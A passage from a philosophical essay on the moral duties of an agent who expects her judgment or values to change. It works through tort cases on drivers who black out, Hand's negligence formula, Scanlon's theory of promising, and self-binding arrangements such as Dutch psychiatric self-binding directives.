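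According to Chief Justice Hallows (1970), in *Breunig v. American Family Insurance*, a sudden mental illness excuses a driver on the same terms as a heart attack or a seizure. The illness must prevent her from understanding her duty to drive carefully or from controlling the car, and she must have had no forewarning of it. He thought it unjust to hold people responsible for conduct they couldn't avoid if they hadn't known of their incapacity beforehand.

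Veith's psychiatrist testified that she had no forewarning, and friends said she had seemed normal for some months. But in August 1965, before the accident, she had visited a religious shrine and come away believing that the world was about to end and that God had picked her to survive. She told her daughter about her visions. The jury inferred that she knew enough about her condition to realise she shouldn't drive. Two jurors disagreed, saying they could find no evidence of forewarning. Hallows conceded that the evidence might not be strong but let the verdict stand, comparing Veith to someone with a known heart condition.

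The comparison is doubtful. Someone with a heart condition knows that having a heart attack while driving would be dangerous. Veith's visions would have alarmed an observer, but if she took them for revelations, she had no reason to think they made her a dangerous driver. A court may still hold her to the standard of a reasonable person, but it is harder to blame her for ignoring warning signs she couldn't recognise.

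When an agent's judgment or values may change gradually, her ability to read the warning signs may fail first. So she has to act early, on weaker evidence than she could have if she waited.

Hallows also reviewed earlier Wisconsin cases about drivers who fell asleep. The judges in those cases had reasoned that drowsiness always comes before sleep, so a driver who ignores it and keeps driving is negligent. One driver had tried to stay awake, but that didn't excuse him, because he could have taken effective steps or stopped driving. A treasurer who only renews her resolution not to gamble is in much the same position if a phone call to the bank would protect the money better.

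### A driver who followed his doctors' advice

In April 1967, Thomas Jenner had a seizure while driving home from work and crashed through the wall of a bicycle shop, injuring its co-owner, Maxine Hammontree. According to Justice Lillie's opinion for the California Court of Appeal in *Hammontree v. Jenner* (1971), Jenner had earlier seizures in 1952 and 1953, and from 1955 a new drug controlled his epilepsy. He took it as prescribed and saw his doctor regularly, and the doctor thought it was safe for him to drive. The licensing authority knew about his condition.

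During the trial the Hammontrees withdrew their claim that Jenner had been negligent and argued instead for *strict liability*, under which a person pays for harm whether or not he was at fault. Manufacturers were already strictly liable for injuries from defective products, and the Hammontrees said that a driver who knows about his condition is, like a manufacturer, the only person who can foresee the danger.

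Lillie saw some logic in this but refused to extend the rule. She said that manufacturers, unlike a man driving home from work, are part of a commercial enterprise that should bear the cost of the injuries its products cause. A new rule for drivers would also cause confusion in insurance settlements unless the legislature worked out the details. The Hammontrees' version would also have covered drivers who did not know anything was wrong with them.

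In law, someone who creates a danger has to take reasonable care but doesn't have to guarantee that nobody will be hurt. Decina and Jenner both had epilepsy and took medication for it, but Decina had blacked out four or five times in the year before he killed the girls, while Jenner had driven for over a decade with his condition under control. Neglecting a precaution also counts against a driver. A 2017 decision published by the New York Courts cites the case of a man who hadn't taken his prescribed medication, had a seizure while driving a sanitation truck and killed two people. The appeal judges upheld his manslaughter conviction and called his actions reckless.

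Lillie's reasons mostly concern what courts and insurers can manage, so they don't show that Jenner owed Maxine Hammontree nothing. He benefited from driving, and she bore some of the harm. In *Bashi v. Wodarz*, Ardaiz (1996) quotes California's rule that between an innocent passenger and an innocent fainting driver, the passenger must suffer. The older insanity cases that Hallows discusses took the opposite view, that if one of two innocent people has to bear a loss, it should be the one who caused it. On that view, a blameless driver would still owe compensation, and one who knows about his condition should at least make sure he can pay it.

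### Blame that goes back to an earlier choice

Philosophers call the reasoning in *Decina* *tracing*. An agent who lacked knowledge or control when she caused a harm may still be to blame for it because of something she did earlier, when she had enough of both. In Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyesight. He doesn't know about the danger, but would have if he had kept up with his medical journals. Smith calls this earlier failure the *benighting act*, and asks whether the doctor is to blame for the injury or only for neglecting his reading.

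Suppose a colleague neglects the same journals but never has to treat a premature baby. If the doctors are to blame only for not reading, they are equally to blame, even though one damaged a child's eyesight and the other hurt nobody. If the first doctor is more to blame, the difference comes from which patients happened to come in. The same puzzle arises when we compare Decina with a driver who had the same history but got home safely.

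A changing agent doesn't need to settle this question. On either answer, the doctor ought to have read his journals, and Decina ought not to have driven alone that afternoon. Tracing assigns blame after the event, but it only makes sense if the agent ought to have acted differently beforehand. Anyone who accepts the reasoning in *Decina* must therefore accept that the agent had a duty before the harm, when the agent could still fulfil it.

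Manuel Vargas doubts that tracing explains as much as people think. In *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), he describes Jeff, a manager who lays off his employees callously. Jeff deliberately became a jerk at school after noticing that jerks did better with girls. We readily blame the adult Jeff for his callousness, but as a teenager he could hardly have foreseen how he would one day dismiss his staff, so it is unclear how the blame can be traced to his earlier choice. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini reply in *The Truth about Tracing* (2009) that young Jeff only had to foresee that he would treat some people badly, not the details of the layoffs.

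Their reply may justify blaming Jeff, but it does less to show what he should have done for his future employees, apart from not becoming a jerk. He couldn't have warned people he had never met, or arranged a safeguard for a job he didn't have. The young idealist who may lose his generosity by middle age is in a similar position. The treasurer, by contrast, knows which account is at risk, whose money is in it and how she would lose it, so Vargas's doubts hardly apply to her.

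We also don't need tracing to blame her for a relapse, since the bet would be her own free act. The drivers' cases concern what she does before then. If someone who would be innocent at the moment of harm has to take precautions, it would be strange to require less of someone who would be guilty. The possibilist will answer that she can prevent the harm simply by not gambling. But the drowsy driver who was sure he could stay awake could also have prevented the harm by doing so, and the Wisconsin judges still expected him to stop driving.

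This also supports Unruh's view that we have more reason to prevent harm we would otherwise do ourselves than to rescue people from unconnected harm. Suppose the treasurer has one free hour before the bank closes. She can arrange a second signature for her own club or help the cricket club, whose treasurer has the same history, to arrange one. The sums and the odds are equal, but her own members would have a complaint if she spent the hour on the cricket club, because they are exposed to the danger by her holding their account. The cricket club can make the same complaint against its own treasurer.

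### How much care is enough

Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Second Circuit, 1947) gave the best-known test of how much care a risky activity requires. In January 1944, six barges broke loose in New York harbour after two men from a tug had readjusted their lines. One barge, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her, and she sank with her cargo of flour. Nearby tugs could have kept her afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. The bargee, who was supposed to look after her, had left 21 hours earlier and later made up a story to explain his absence. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless and should bear part of the loss.

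Hand said that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (*P*), the gravity of the injury if it does (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). An owner who doesn't take a precaution is liable if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so it makes sense to compare *B* with how much the precaution reduces *P* × *L*. Suppose a second signature would cost the club £200 a year in fees and delays and would cut the chance of losing the £30,000 from 10% to 1%. The expected loss would fall by £2,700, from £3,000 to £300, so the treasurer clearly ought to arrange it.

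The test also limits what she has to do. Giving up all access to the account might remove the remaining 1% risk, but if that cost the club another £400 a year, it would save only £300. Resigning might not reduce the risk any further than the signature does. If one treasurer in a hundred would do the same damage, an ordinary successor with sole control of the account would also bring the risk down to about 1%, and the club would have to find that successor.

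The table shows how the result depends on the treasurer, assuming that a second signature always removes nine-tenths of the risk.

| Chance of losing the £30,000 this year | Expected loss | Saving from a second signature | Saving less the £200 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (the treasurer) | £3,000 | £2,700 | £2,500 |
| 1% (an ordinary treasurer) | £300 | £270 | £70 |
| 0.2% (an unusually safe one) | £60 | £54 | −£146 |

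The signature isn't worth its cost if the chance is below about one in 135. The probability above which an agent must act depends on the size of the loss and the burden of the precaution. A one-in-500 chance of loss wouldn't justify spending £200 to protect £30,000, but a one-in-500 chance of blacking out could justify keeping a driver off the road if he would be carrying fifty passengers.

Regulators have to turn this kind of comparison into rules. The European Commission's *Epilepsy and Driving in Europe* (2021) looks for an acceptable level of risk, then considers how long a patient must go without a seizure to reach it. It calculates the risk separately for "group 2" vehicles, mainly lorries and buses, and takes account of the risks of other transport. The treasurer's equivalent of the seizure-free period is the time since her last bet, and she should revise her 10% as the years pass.

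The agent needn't be sure about her condition. Under the New York rule on recklessness, a driver must be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and consciously disregard it. In the Wisconsin negligence cases, it was enough that the driver should reasonably have foreseen the danger. The lower standard seems right for a moral duty to take a precaution that requires little effort, since an agent could otherwise escape the duty by refusing to think about her history. Smith's doctor was at fault because he hadn't found out. If the treasurer could learn from an hour with a counsellor whether her 10% is nearer 2% or 30%, then under Hand's comparison she has a reason to spend the hour.

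### What the calculation omits

Hand put no numbers into his formula and offered it only as a possible way to clarify the idea. He thought that local custom might settle whether a bargee had to be aboard at night, and that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He held only that the owner should have had someone on board during daylight working hours, in a harbour crowded with wartime traffic.

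His remark about prison matters to anyone with a history like the treasurer's. Enough small precautions, each justified on its own, could together keep her from holding any position of trust. The burden has to include the combined effect of living under all of them.

It is less clear which of her other burdens count. The £200 comes out of the club's funds, but she may care far more about keeping her past private. If she valued her privacy at £3,000, the total burden would be £3,200, more than the £2,700 saved, and she would be excused under the test. It is hard to believe that she may leave other people's savings exposed because she is easily embarrassed. She would have a better excuse if the precaution meant losing her livelihood. In this case she can probably ask the bank for a second signature without telling anyone why.

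The members also have no say in the calculation. They might prefer to save the £200 and take the risk, and it is their money. An expected loss of £3,000 may sound affordable, but losing the full £30,000 might close the club. The formula gives the same answer whether a storm, a seizure or a theft causes the loss. If Unruh's ranking is right, the treasurer should sometimes take a precaution even when it costs a little more than it is expected to save.

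The 10% is the least reliable number, because the treasurer estimated it herself and has an interest in its being low. Even if the true figure were 2%, the signature would save £540 and still be worth having. If her estimate makes some other precaution look only slightly too expensive, she should be suspicious of the result.

### Whether a disposition can wrong anyone

A critic could accept all this about barges and cars and still deny that it applies to the treasurer. The critic could argue that Decina acted by driving, while the treasurer has done nothing except be someone who might gamble, and that merely having a tendency doesn't wrong anyone.

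The United States Supreme Court took a similar view of criminal law in *Robinson v. California* (1962), which Open Casebook also reprints. California had made it an offence to "be addicted to the use of narcotics", and a jury could convict Robinson without finding that he had used any drugs in the state. The court struck the law down as cruel and unusual punishment, comparing it to jailing someone for having a cold. But it left states free to punish people for buying or using drugs, and to require treatment.

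The distinction between a condition and an act counts against the critic here. New York prosecuted Decina for driving when he knew he had seizures, and his epilepsy alone would have been no offence. Likewise, if the treasurer wrongs the members, she does so by continuing to sign cheques on an account that only she controls, not by having a history of gambling. She accepted the job and can change the arrangement or resign. If she gave up the account, she would still have the same tendency but would no longer owe the members a duty on this ground.

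The critic is right that the agent must have helped expose others to the danger. In *Martin v. State*, police officers arrested a drunken man at home, took him onto a highway and charged him with being drunk there. An Alabama court overturned his conviction because the statute presupposed that he had gone there voluntarily. An agent whom others have pushed into a dangerous position hasn't created the danger as Decina did, but if she stays when she could safely leave, that may become her own choice.

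The argument is weakest when the activity is part of ordinary life. In *State v. Utter* (1971), Claude Utter stabbed to death the son he lived with, after a day of heavy drinking. Utter had fought in the jungle in the Second World War, and testified that in the 1950s he had twice reacted violently when people came up behind him unexpectedly. He claimed to remember nothing of the stabbing and argued that it might have been an automatic response left over from his military training. The Washington judges agreed that something a person does while unconscious is not an act, but upheld his manslaughter conviction because there was no evidence of what had happened during the stabbing.

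If Utter's explanation was true, he exposed his son to danger by living with him. Expecting him to live alone for the rest of his life because of two incidents years before would be harsh, but he could have drunk less and told his son never to approach him from behind. When an agent can't reasonably be expected to give up an activity, the agent has a duty to do it more safely.

### Why it isn't a duty for everyone

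Desmond's list of sneezing drivers suggests a further difficulty. If anyone with a known risk of losing control is endangering others, then everyone in a position of trust may be doing so.

The table supports part of this. Even with an ordinary treasurer, who has a 1% chance of taking the money, a second signature would save the club slightly more than it would cost. But it follows that clubs should require two signatures from every treasurer. The members know as much about treasurers in general as she does, so they can adopt the rule without any confession from her. The rule would also achieve most of what this treasurer ought to do, because it would protect the money whoever held the office.

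Where there is no such rule, her duty depends on what she knows about herself that the members don't. Decina's knowledge set him apart from other drivers in the same way. The objection would succeed only if a duty to act on specific evidence implied a duty to act on the mere fact of being human. Hand's test does not support that implication, because most people's chance of doing a particular harm is too small to justify more than the usual precautions.

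This leaves an unfairness, because a treasurer who has looked honestly at her past has to do more than one who poses the same risk of theft but has never had reason to suspect it. But only the first treasurer has evidence she can act on, and the second will have the same duty as soon as she learns of the risk.

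## Duties that come from creating expectations

The members have a claim on the treasurer because she puts their money at risk. People with no money in the club can also have a claim on her if they make plans because of something she told them.

Suppose the club hires a builder to replace its roof in June and will pay him out of the £30,000 in its account. He expects to make £5,000 on the job. Another customer has offered him work that month that would earn him £4,000, and wants an answer by 1 May. In April the builder asks the treasurer whether the money will be there, and she says it will. If he turns the other customer down and she then gambles the money away, he will earn nothing in June. He will have lost £4,000 through *reliance*, which means acting on the expectation that someone will do something, so that one loses if they don't.

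The philosopher T. M. Scanlon treats promising as one instance of a broader duty towards people whose expectations we have raised. He developed this view in *Promises and Practices* (1990) and *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on promises retells his example of two hunters from different societies who meet on opposite banks of a river, each with the other's lost weapon at his feet. They share no custom of promising, but Scanlon thinks they can still bind themselves to return the weapons.

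Some of what Scanlon condemns is plain deception. His Principle M, which Lee (2010) reproduces in *Scanlon's Principle M*, forbids getting someone to act by leading them to expect something in return that one does not intend to do. The treasurer hasn't broken this principle, because she intends to leave the money alone. An agent who may change usually means what she says at the time, so her duties have to come from Scanlon's other principles.

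### Due care, loss prevention and fidelity

The principle of *due care* applies to what the treasurer says in April. It requires her to take care not to lead people to form reasonable but false expectations about what she will do, if they could lose a lot by relying on those expectations. She has told the builder something as a certainty, though she thinks there is a 10% chance it will turn out false, and she knows he is about to refuse other work because of it.

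The truth might not have changed his decision. A 90% chance of £5,000 is worth £4,500 on average, still more than £4,000. If her chance of relapsing were 30%, the roof would be worth only £3,500 and he would do better with the other job. But he may have a mortgage payment due in June and be unable to take even a 10% risk. She can't know whether this is so, which is a reason to let him decide.

Under the principle of *loss prevention*, if she has raised the expectation, whether deliberately or carelessly, she must take reasonable steps to stop the builder from losing by it. Suppose she catches herself reading the racing pages on 20 April and now puts her chance of a relapse at 40%. If she rings the builder that day, he can take the other job and earn his £4,000. He misses the extra £1,000 he hoped to make on the roof, but he is no worse off for having trusted her.

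The same call on 10 May would be useless, because the other customer would have hired somebody else. She would then have to protect the money or be ready to pay the builder £4,000. Scanlon's principle allows compensation, but a gambler who has just relapsed is unlikely to have £4,000, and an agent whose values have changed may have the money but see no reason to pay. So an agent who expects to change should warn people while they can still use the warning, rather than plan to compensate them later.

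Now suppose that in April the builder said he needed to be sure, and the treasurer promised him that the money would be there. The principle of *fidelity* then applies. Van Roojen sets out its six conditions in *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*: (1) she intentionally leads him to expect that she will do something; (2) she knows he wants to be assured of it; (3) she speaks in order to assure him and has good reason to think she has succeeded; (4) he knows that she has these beliefs and intentions; (5) she intends him to know this and knows that he does; and (6) he knows that she has this intention and knowledge. She must then do what she said she would, unless he consents to her not doing it or she has some special justification.

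Calling him on 20 April is no longer enough. He may release her by saying he will take the other job, or he may say that she promised and should go to the bank and arrange a second signature. If she does nothing beyond the call, she fails him even though he still has time to avoid any loss. Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) similarly contrasts Scanlon's other principles, under which a person may warn or compensate, with fidelity, under which she must do what she promised.

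Scanlon's case of the Guilty Secret shows why reliance can't be the whole explanation. A man asks you to promise not to tell an embarrassing story about him. He would have done nothing differently if you had refused, so breaking the promise can't wrong him by spoiling his plans. Thomsen (2011), in *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises*, gives the example of a mother who makes her son promise to look after his younger brother during a week abroad. She would like peace of mind, but mainly she wants somebody to look after the boy. If the elder son rang on the third day to say he was about to leave his brother alone, his warning would be accurate, but she would still have received very little of what he promised.

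A warning given before a promise can prevent a duty from arising. Scanlon thinks an act is wrong if no principles that everyone could reasonably accept would permit it. He argues that nobody could reasonably reject a duty to keep promises, because it is so easy to avoid taking on. According to Thomsen, Scanlon suggests saying, "This is what I intend to do, but I may change my mind." If the treasurer says this in April, she never gives the assurance, but the builder can still hold her to her word if she says it after promising.

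Someone who learns she can't keep a promise should still tell the other person. *The Mental States First Theory of Promising* (Liberman, 2015) quotes Judith Jarvis Thomson on this situation: "[I] may not simply wash my hands of the matter". The promisor has to explain herself, apologise or do the next best thing, and she owes more if the other person has already relied on her.

### Why a promise should reassure anyone

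On Scanlon's view, a promise can make the builder surer of his money because the treasurer would wrong him by breaking her word. But under the principle of fidelity, she would wrong him only if he already believed her.

Wallace and Kolodny (2003) press this charge of circularity in *Promises and Practices Revisited*. Van Roojen quotes their argument, which in the builder's case is that fidelity can reassure him only if it already binds the treasurer, and it binds her only if he already expects her to keep the money safe. His expectation must therefore come from somewhere else. Wallace and Kolodny find it in the social practice of promising. People who use the practice have a duty not to exploit it, and this gives the builder a first reason to expect payment. Fidelity then adds an obligation that she owes to him in particular.

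They add fidelity because a duty to uphold a practice is owed to everyone who benefits from it, but only the builder can release the treasurer from her promise beforehand or forgive her afterwards for breaking it. If her only duty were to uphold the practice, everyone who benefits from it could complain on equal terms when she broke her word.

Thomsen explains Scanlon's own reply. It would already be wrong for the treasurer to try to convince the builder that she intended to keep the money safe if she didn't. By promising, she shows that she takes this wrong seriously, so he can infer that her intention is settled. The duty of fidelity applies only once he has formed an expectation based on that intention. Critics answer that knowing what someone intends is too weak a basis for the confidence that a promise is supposed to give. This criticism is very damaging to Scanlon's reply when the agent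 may change, because the builder needs to know what the treasurer will do in June, and he can't be sure of that from her intention in April, even though he has no reason to doubt it.

Van Roojen defends Scanlon with a story about moving house. He and a companion were driving to Nebraska in two vehicles, before cheap mobile phones, when they lost each other. Both stopped and rang van Roojen's parents, about five minutes apart, because each expected the other to do so. Each call would have been pointless without the other, but both were reasonable. He thinks promising can work in a similar way. The treasurer's sincere statement gives the builder a weak reason to expect payment, which gives her some obligation. That obligation gives him a stronger reason to expect payment. Both can see where this leads without going through the steps.

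This answers the logical complaint, but the builder can be more confident only if the treasurer will still respond to the obligation when the time comes. If she is tempted in June, knowing that she promised may help her stop. If her values have changed and she no longer cares about keeping her word, or if she has lost control, her promise won't make the money any safer. Promises are therefore a better defence against temptation than against the other kinds of change.

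### Promises that nobody believes

A further problem with Scanlon's view is that the more thoroughly an agent warns someone that she may fail, the less her promise binds her. Suppose the treasurer tells the builder about every relapse she has ever had, and then promises him that the money will be there. He doesn't believe her, so she has not led him to expect anything, and under the principle of fidelity she owes him nothing.

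Scanlon accepts such a result in his case of the Profligate Pal, a friend who has broken so many promises that nobody expects him to repay a loan. In *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, Encarnacion (2024) defends Scanlon against the charge of circularity but objects that his theory wrongly implies that some people cannot make binding promises.

Passi (2023), in *Promising by Normative Assurance*, describes an artist whose unreliable friend Abe promises to help install a picture at an exhibition. The artist wants his help but doesn't expect to get it. Over the following weeks Abe turns up on time to several meetings, and the artist begins to trust him and doesn't pay anyone else to help. If Abe then stays away, he surely wrongs the artist, although his promise created no expectation when he made it. Passi objects that Wallace and Kolodny's theory would leave Abe with a duty to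 everyone who shares the practice of promising but no special duty to the artist.

Passi's solution is that a promisor can assure someone that she will *wrong* them if she doesn't do something, without assuring them that she *will* do it. They can accept this assurance while doubting her. On this view, the treasurer may warn the builder fully and still bind herself to him. But all he gains for certain is the right to complain, which doesn't give him money for his mortgage, so he would be sensible to ask for a deposit.

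### Whether someone who expects to fail may promise

Whether such a promise binds the treasurer is a separate question from whether she is right to make it. In his lecture slides, *Marušić on the conditions for promising and deciding*, Gava quotes Marušić on the difficulty. If we believe we will do the hard thing we are promising, we seem to believe it against the evidence, but if we don't believe it, the promise seems insincere. Marušić illustrates this with a smoker who firmly decides to quit, knowing that most people who do so start again.

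Marušić (2013), in *Promising against the Evidence*, argues that we can sometimes promise responsibly in this position. When an act is up to us, he says, our reasons for doing it help determine whether we can rationally believe that we will do it. The treasurer has excellent reasons to leave the club's money alone, and doing so is up to her. So despite her record, she may be able to believe that she will, and promise sincerely.

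Even if Marušić is right about the treasurer, the builder is in a different position because he can't decide whether she gambles. Her reasons for not gambling may justify her own confidence, but her earlier relapses are still evidence that he would want to see before refusing other work. Marušić recognises that someone who promises against the evidence risks misleading the person she promises. The treasurer can reduce that risk by telling the builder about her relapses when she makes the promise.

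Smith (1997), in *A Paradox of Promising*, remarks that insincere promises are wrong because they are unlikely to be kept. If so, a sincere promise that is just as unlikely to be kept is wrong for the same reason, even if the speaker believes she will keep it. According to *The Promising Puzzle*, it is always morally problematic to promise against the evidence, but our evidence often supports the belief that we will succeed where many others, or we ourselves, have failed. On this view, the treasurer can improve her evidence before she promises. Once she has arranged a second signature that cuts the risk to 1%, her promise to the builder is as safe as an ordinary treasurer's.

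She could also promise him the second signature, which she can arrange this afternoon, before any change in her will or values could interfere. An agent who doesn't trust her later self does better to promise protections she can put in place now than to promise good behaviour next year.

### Marriage vows

At their wedding, many people make a far more ambitious promise than the treasurer's. Marušić, in *Promising Against the Evidence #1*, uses the promise to spend the rest of one's life with someone as an example of his puzzle, since couples know how often such promises fail. In *An Argument Against Marriage* (2003), the philosopher Dan Moller argues that couples who vow lasting love are promising a feeling, which nobody can guarantee. If the feeling fades, they must either break the vow or stay in a marriage without the love that was the point of it.

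One reply is that the vow concerns conduct. A husband can promise to be faithful, to share his income and to stay when his wife is ill, because he can do all of these whatever he feels. He can keep a vow of this kind, but it gives his wife less to rely on. If she thought he was promising love, she may have given up a career in another city for something he never promised.

Another reply is that nobody can promise a feeling. Elizabeth Brake argues in *Is Divorce Promise-Breaking?* (2011) that vows to love fail as promises because people can't promise what they can't do. Liberman likewise holds that a promise is valid only if the speaker believes the act is within her control. She gives the example of a diver who has already left the board and promises to hit the water. But Liberman requires only some control, and people do have some control over love. They can spend time together, deal with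 resentments early and stay away from an attractive colleague. A person whose feelings may change can honestly vow to do these things, though such a vow is less romantic.

Moller's argument also has less force where both partners know the risks. The bride and groom have read the same divorce statistics, so neither misleads the other by vowing despite them. But if the groom has left two earlier partners as soon as the excitement wore off and the bride doesn't know, he has specific evidence about himself, as the treasurer does, and he should tell her even if his vow is sincere.

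The same limit applies to promises about values. Parfit's young Russian can sign a document today, but he can't guarantee that he will still care about the peasants when he is middle-aged.

### "I promise", "I intend to" and "I will try"

If the treasurer doesn't want to promise, she can tell the builder what she intends. Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, distinguishes commitments we make to other people, such as promising and assuring, from those we make to ourselves, such as intending and resolving. Only commitments to other people allow them to rely on us to follow through.

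In one of van Roojen's examples, you tell someone that you are going to the hardware store, realise halfway there that it doesn't stock the part you need, and go to the auto parts shop instead. You haven't wronged anybody, since nobody wanted an assurance about where you would shop. But van Roojen accepts that if you had said it to give someone an assurance they wanted, you might owe it to them to go, even without promising. The treasurer's situation is close to this second case. The builder has asked about the money because he is about to turn down £4,000, so he will probably take "I intend to keep it safe" as an assurance unless she makes clear that it isn't one.

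The treasurer could say instead that she will try not to spend the roof money. *Promising to Try* (D'Cruz and Kalef, 2015) argues that responsible people typically promise only to try when they see a significant chance that they won't succeed. *What's wrong with promising to try?* (Marušić, 2017) objects that this is always wrong when the act is entirely up to us, because it presents our choice as though circumstances might make it for us. It adds that such a promise can place an unfair burden on the other person. The builder would certainly feel that burden, because he couldn't tell whether to refuse the other job, and he might wonder what could stop her.

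"I will try, but I have failed before" is better, mainly because the builder learns from the second half that there is a risk and where it comes from. He still doesn't know how large the risk is, and he would choose differently at 10% and at 30%. He therefore needs an estimate, or at least an account of how often and how recently she has relapsed.

| What the treasurer says | What the builder may rely on | What she owes him if the risk grows |
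|---|---|---|
| "I promise the money will be there" | The money being there | To keep it there, unless he releases her |
| "I intend to keep the money there" | Her having that intention now | A warning in time for him to change his plans, or protection from the loss |
| "I will try, but I have failed before" | A real effort, with a risk he knows about | The effort, and news of any large increase in the risk |

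The treasurer can also combine a promise with a warning. If she describes her history, arranges the second signature and then makes the promise, the builder can hold her to her word and has good reason to expect his money.

### When nobody promised anything

The members assumed that the treasurer was steady, though they never asked and she never said so. Scanlon's principles apply only to someone who has led other people to expect something. She didn't create this expectation, because the members would assume the same of any treasurer. She may still owe them a second signature because of the danger to their money, but her silence alone hasn't misled them.

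Suppose a member proposes requiring two signatures on every cheque, and the chairman says there is no need with such a reliable treasurer. The treasurer smiles, and the members vote the proposal down. She has said nothing false, but she knows they gave up a safeguard because they believe she is reliable, and she has evidence against this that they would have struggled to find themselves. By accepting the compliment, she helped to mislead them, so she has a false impression to correct. She would have had none to correct if they had rejected the proposal because of its £200 cost.

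A true statement can mislead in the same way. If the builder asks whether the club has ever failed to pay anyone and she says only that it hasn't, he will take this as a sign that his money is safe, though she knows that the club's record is weak evidence about the risk he is running.

Silence can also become misleading gradually. Perhaps the treasurer hadn't gambled for ten years when she took the job, and had good reason to think she was safe. The members have since come to trust her because she keeps the books carefully. When she starts reading the racing pages, they still rely on her record, and only she knows that it is no longer much of a guide to what she will do. An agent whose values are shifting will often be in this position, because friends and colleagues keep making plans based on who she used to be.

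She gave the members no assurance, so fidelity doesn't apply. She can meet the duty of loss prevention by warning them or by protecting the money. She doesn't have to tell them why she is doing so, unless the law expects more candour from people who manage others' affairs. She can say she would prefer two signatures, and make sure the club adopts the rule, without mentioning gambling.

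## Restraints set up in advance, and whether the changed agent may cancel them

The treasurer could get the club to adopt the two-signature rule today, but if she wanted to gamble in August, she could call the bank and cancel it. If the bank takes instructions from her alone, the rule will last only as long as her resolve, which she already doubts. She needs some form of *self-binding*, which means arranging now for someone or something to limit or overrule one's later choices.

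The usual model is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens' song and survive it. He told his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him when he begged them to let him go. Pelc (2026) asks in *Ulysses Unbound* how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. He is their captain both when he gives the order and when he begs for release, and sailors normally obey the latest order.

### Who holds the key

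The treasurer's simplest option is to put the money out of her own reach. She could put the club's savings into a bond that pays nothing out for a year. Nobody can release the money before then, so she can't persuade anyone to give it to her early. But nobody else in the club can reach it either, and if she had done this in April, the club couldn't have paid the builder in June. She may also have overlooked another way to get cash, such as borrowing in the club's name, and one such oversight is enough for the later treasurer to get around the restraint.

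Some American states let people bar themselves from buying guns. Washington passed the first such law in 2018, and Virginia and Utah had followed by 2021. A person signs a form, and the state adds their name to the records that dealers check before a sale. The main aim is to prevent suicides, since a suicidal crisis often passes quickly. People can have their names removed, but only after a delay. In Washington they have to wait at least a week before applying to come off the list, and in Virginia the police remove a name 21 days after the request. Few people signed up in the first years, and the list doesn't affect guns already in the house. Still, the delay is a good idea, because it stops someone from buying a gun on an impulse that lasts a weekend without holding them permanently to a decision they have reconsidered.

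Another option is to require somebody else's consent, as the second signature does. The arrangement then depends on the club secretary. After three years of routine invoices, he may sign a few blank cheques before going on holiday. He may move away, or fall out with the treasurer and refuse to sign anything. A treasurer whose values have changed will also know him well enough to guess which story he would believe.

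Or she could authorise other people to step in. She might tell the chairman to freeze the account if he sees her in a betting shop or she stops producing bank statements. This leaves her free to do her job while she is well. But it works only if the chairman notices, is sure enough to act and acts in time. He might also freeze the account because of a rumour. Psychiatry has the most experience with such arrangements.

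### Self-binding directives in the Netherlands

Many people with bipolar disorder think clearly between episodes of mania and depression. When ill, they may refuse treatment and do things they would normally find appalling, so some write self-binding directives while they are well, asking clinicians to overrule them during an episode.

Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008. The current rules come from the *Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg* (2018), a law on compulsory mental health care that took effect in January 2020. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025) lists what the patient must put in writing: the conditions under which she wants compulsory treatment, the care she wants, how long that care may last, a contact person and how long the document remains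 valid. Because the consequences can be far-reaching, an independent psychiatrist must confirm that she can weigh her own interests when she signs.

A patient who writes a self-binding directive chooses what will trigger it. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham et al., 2023) includes a psychologist's account of one woman's directive, under which manic symptoms or a reduction in her medication would lead to immediate admission and treatment with a drug she had named. Before clinicians can act on the directive, a second, independent psychiatrist has to review the case and a judge has to authorise the treatment.

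Without a directive, the judge has to find that a mental disorder is creating a risk of serious harm, that voluntary care won't remove the risk, and that the proposed treatment is proportionate (Nauta and Meynen, 2025, *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*). Some patients seriously damage their lives before they become that dangerous. One of them told van Melle and colleagues that doctors couldn't have admitted her under the ordinary rules because "I just don't reach that level". Her directive allows them to intervene earlier.

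According to Slabbers, in *De Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg*, a patient may change or withdraw a directive only if she is competent at that moment. She therefore cannot cancel it once illness has made her incompetent. The rule is sensible but hard to apply in the first days of an episode. If a patient rings the clinic, sounding cheerful and lucid, and says she no longer wants the directive, she may have thought it over, or the mania may have started. One patient's directive allowed for "a bit of excitement", and he admitted he found it hard to tell where normal excitement ended.

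### How the directives have worked

Van Melle and colleagues interviewed seven patients who had directives, thirteen professionals and a policy expert between February 2020 and October 2021. Most of the patients and professionals thought the main benefit was greater control over their own or their patients' care. Some said a directive could make compulsion unnecessary by reminding patients what they had wanted when well, so that they accepted treatment voluntarily. These people had chosen to write directives or help with them, so their approval is unsurprising and less informative than what they said about failures.

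One woman had asked in her directive for medication as soon as she was admitted, but her home treatment team didn't tell the ward about the directive for a week, so she went without. Another patient's sister rang to say that the patient was becoming ill. The staff replied that they had seen her the day before and nothing was wrong, but the sister was right. In a third case everyone, including the court, agreed that treatment should begin, but the authorisation still took longer than the three days it was supposed to take. Some patients deteriorate faster than that. Van Melle and colleagues propose that when a patient's psychiatrist and a person she trusts apply together, a judge should hear her and decide within 24 hours.

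Very few Dutch patients have a directive. Professionals often don't know that directives exist, or find them too much work. Nauta and Meynen think the law contains valuable ideas but its paperwork takes time away from care. They also report that compulsory treatment has not fallen as the law's supporters hoped. After the first official evaluation, the Dutch government drafted amendments to strengthen patients' legal position and make the law more workable.

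### What people with bipolar disorder say

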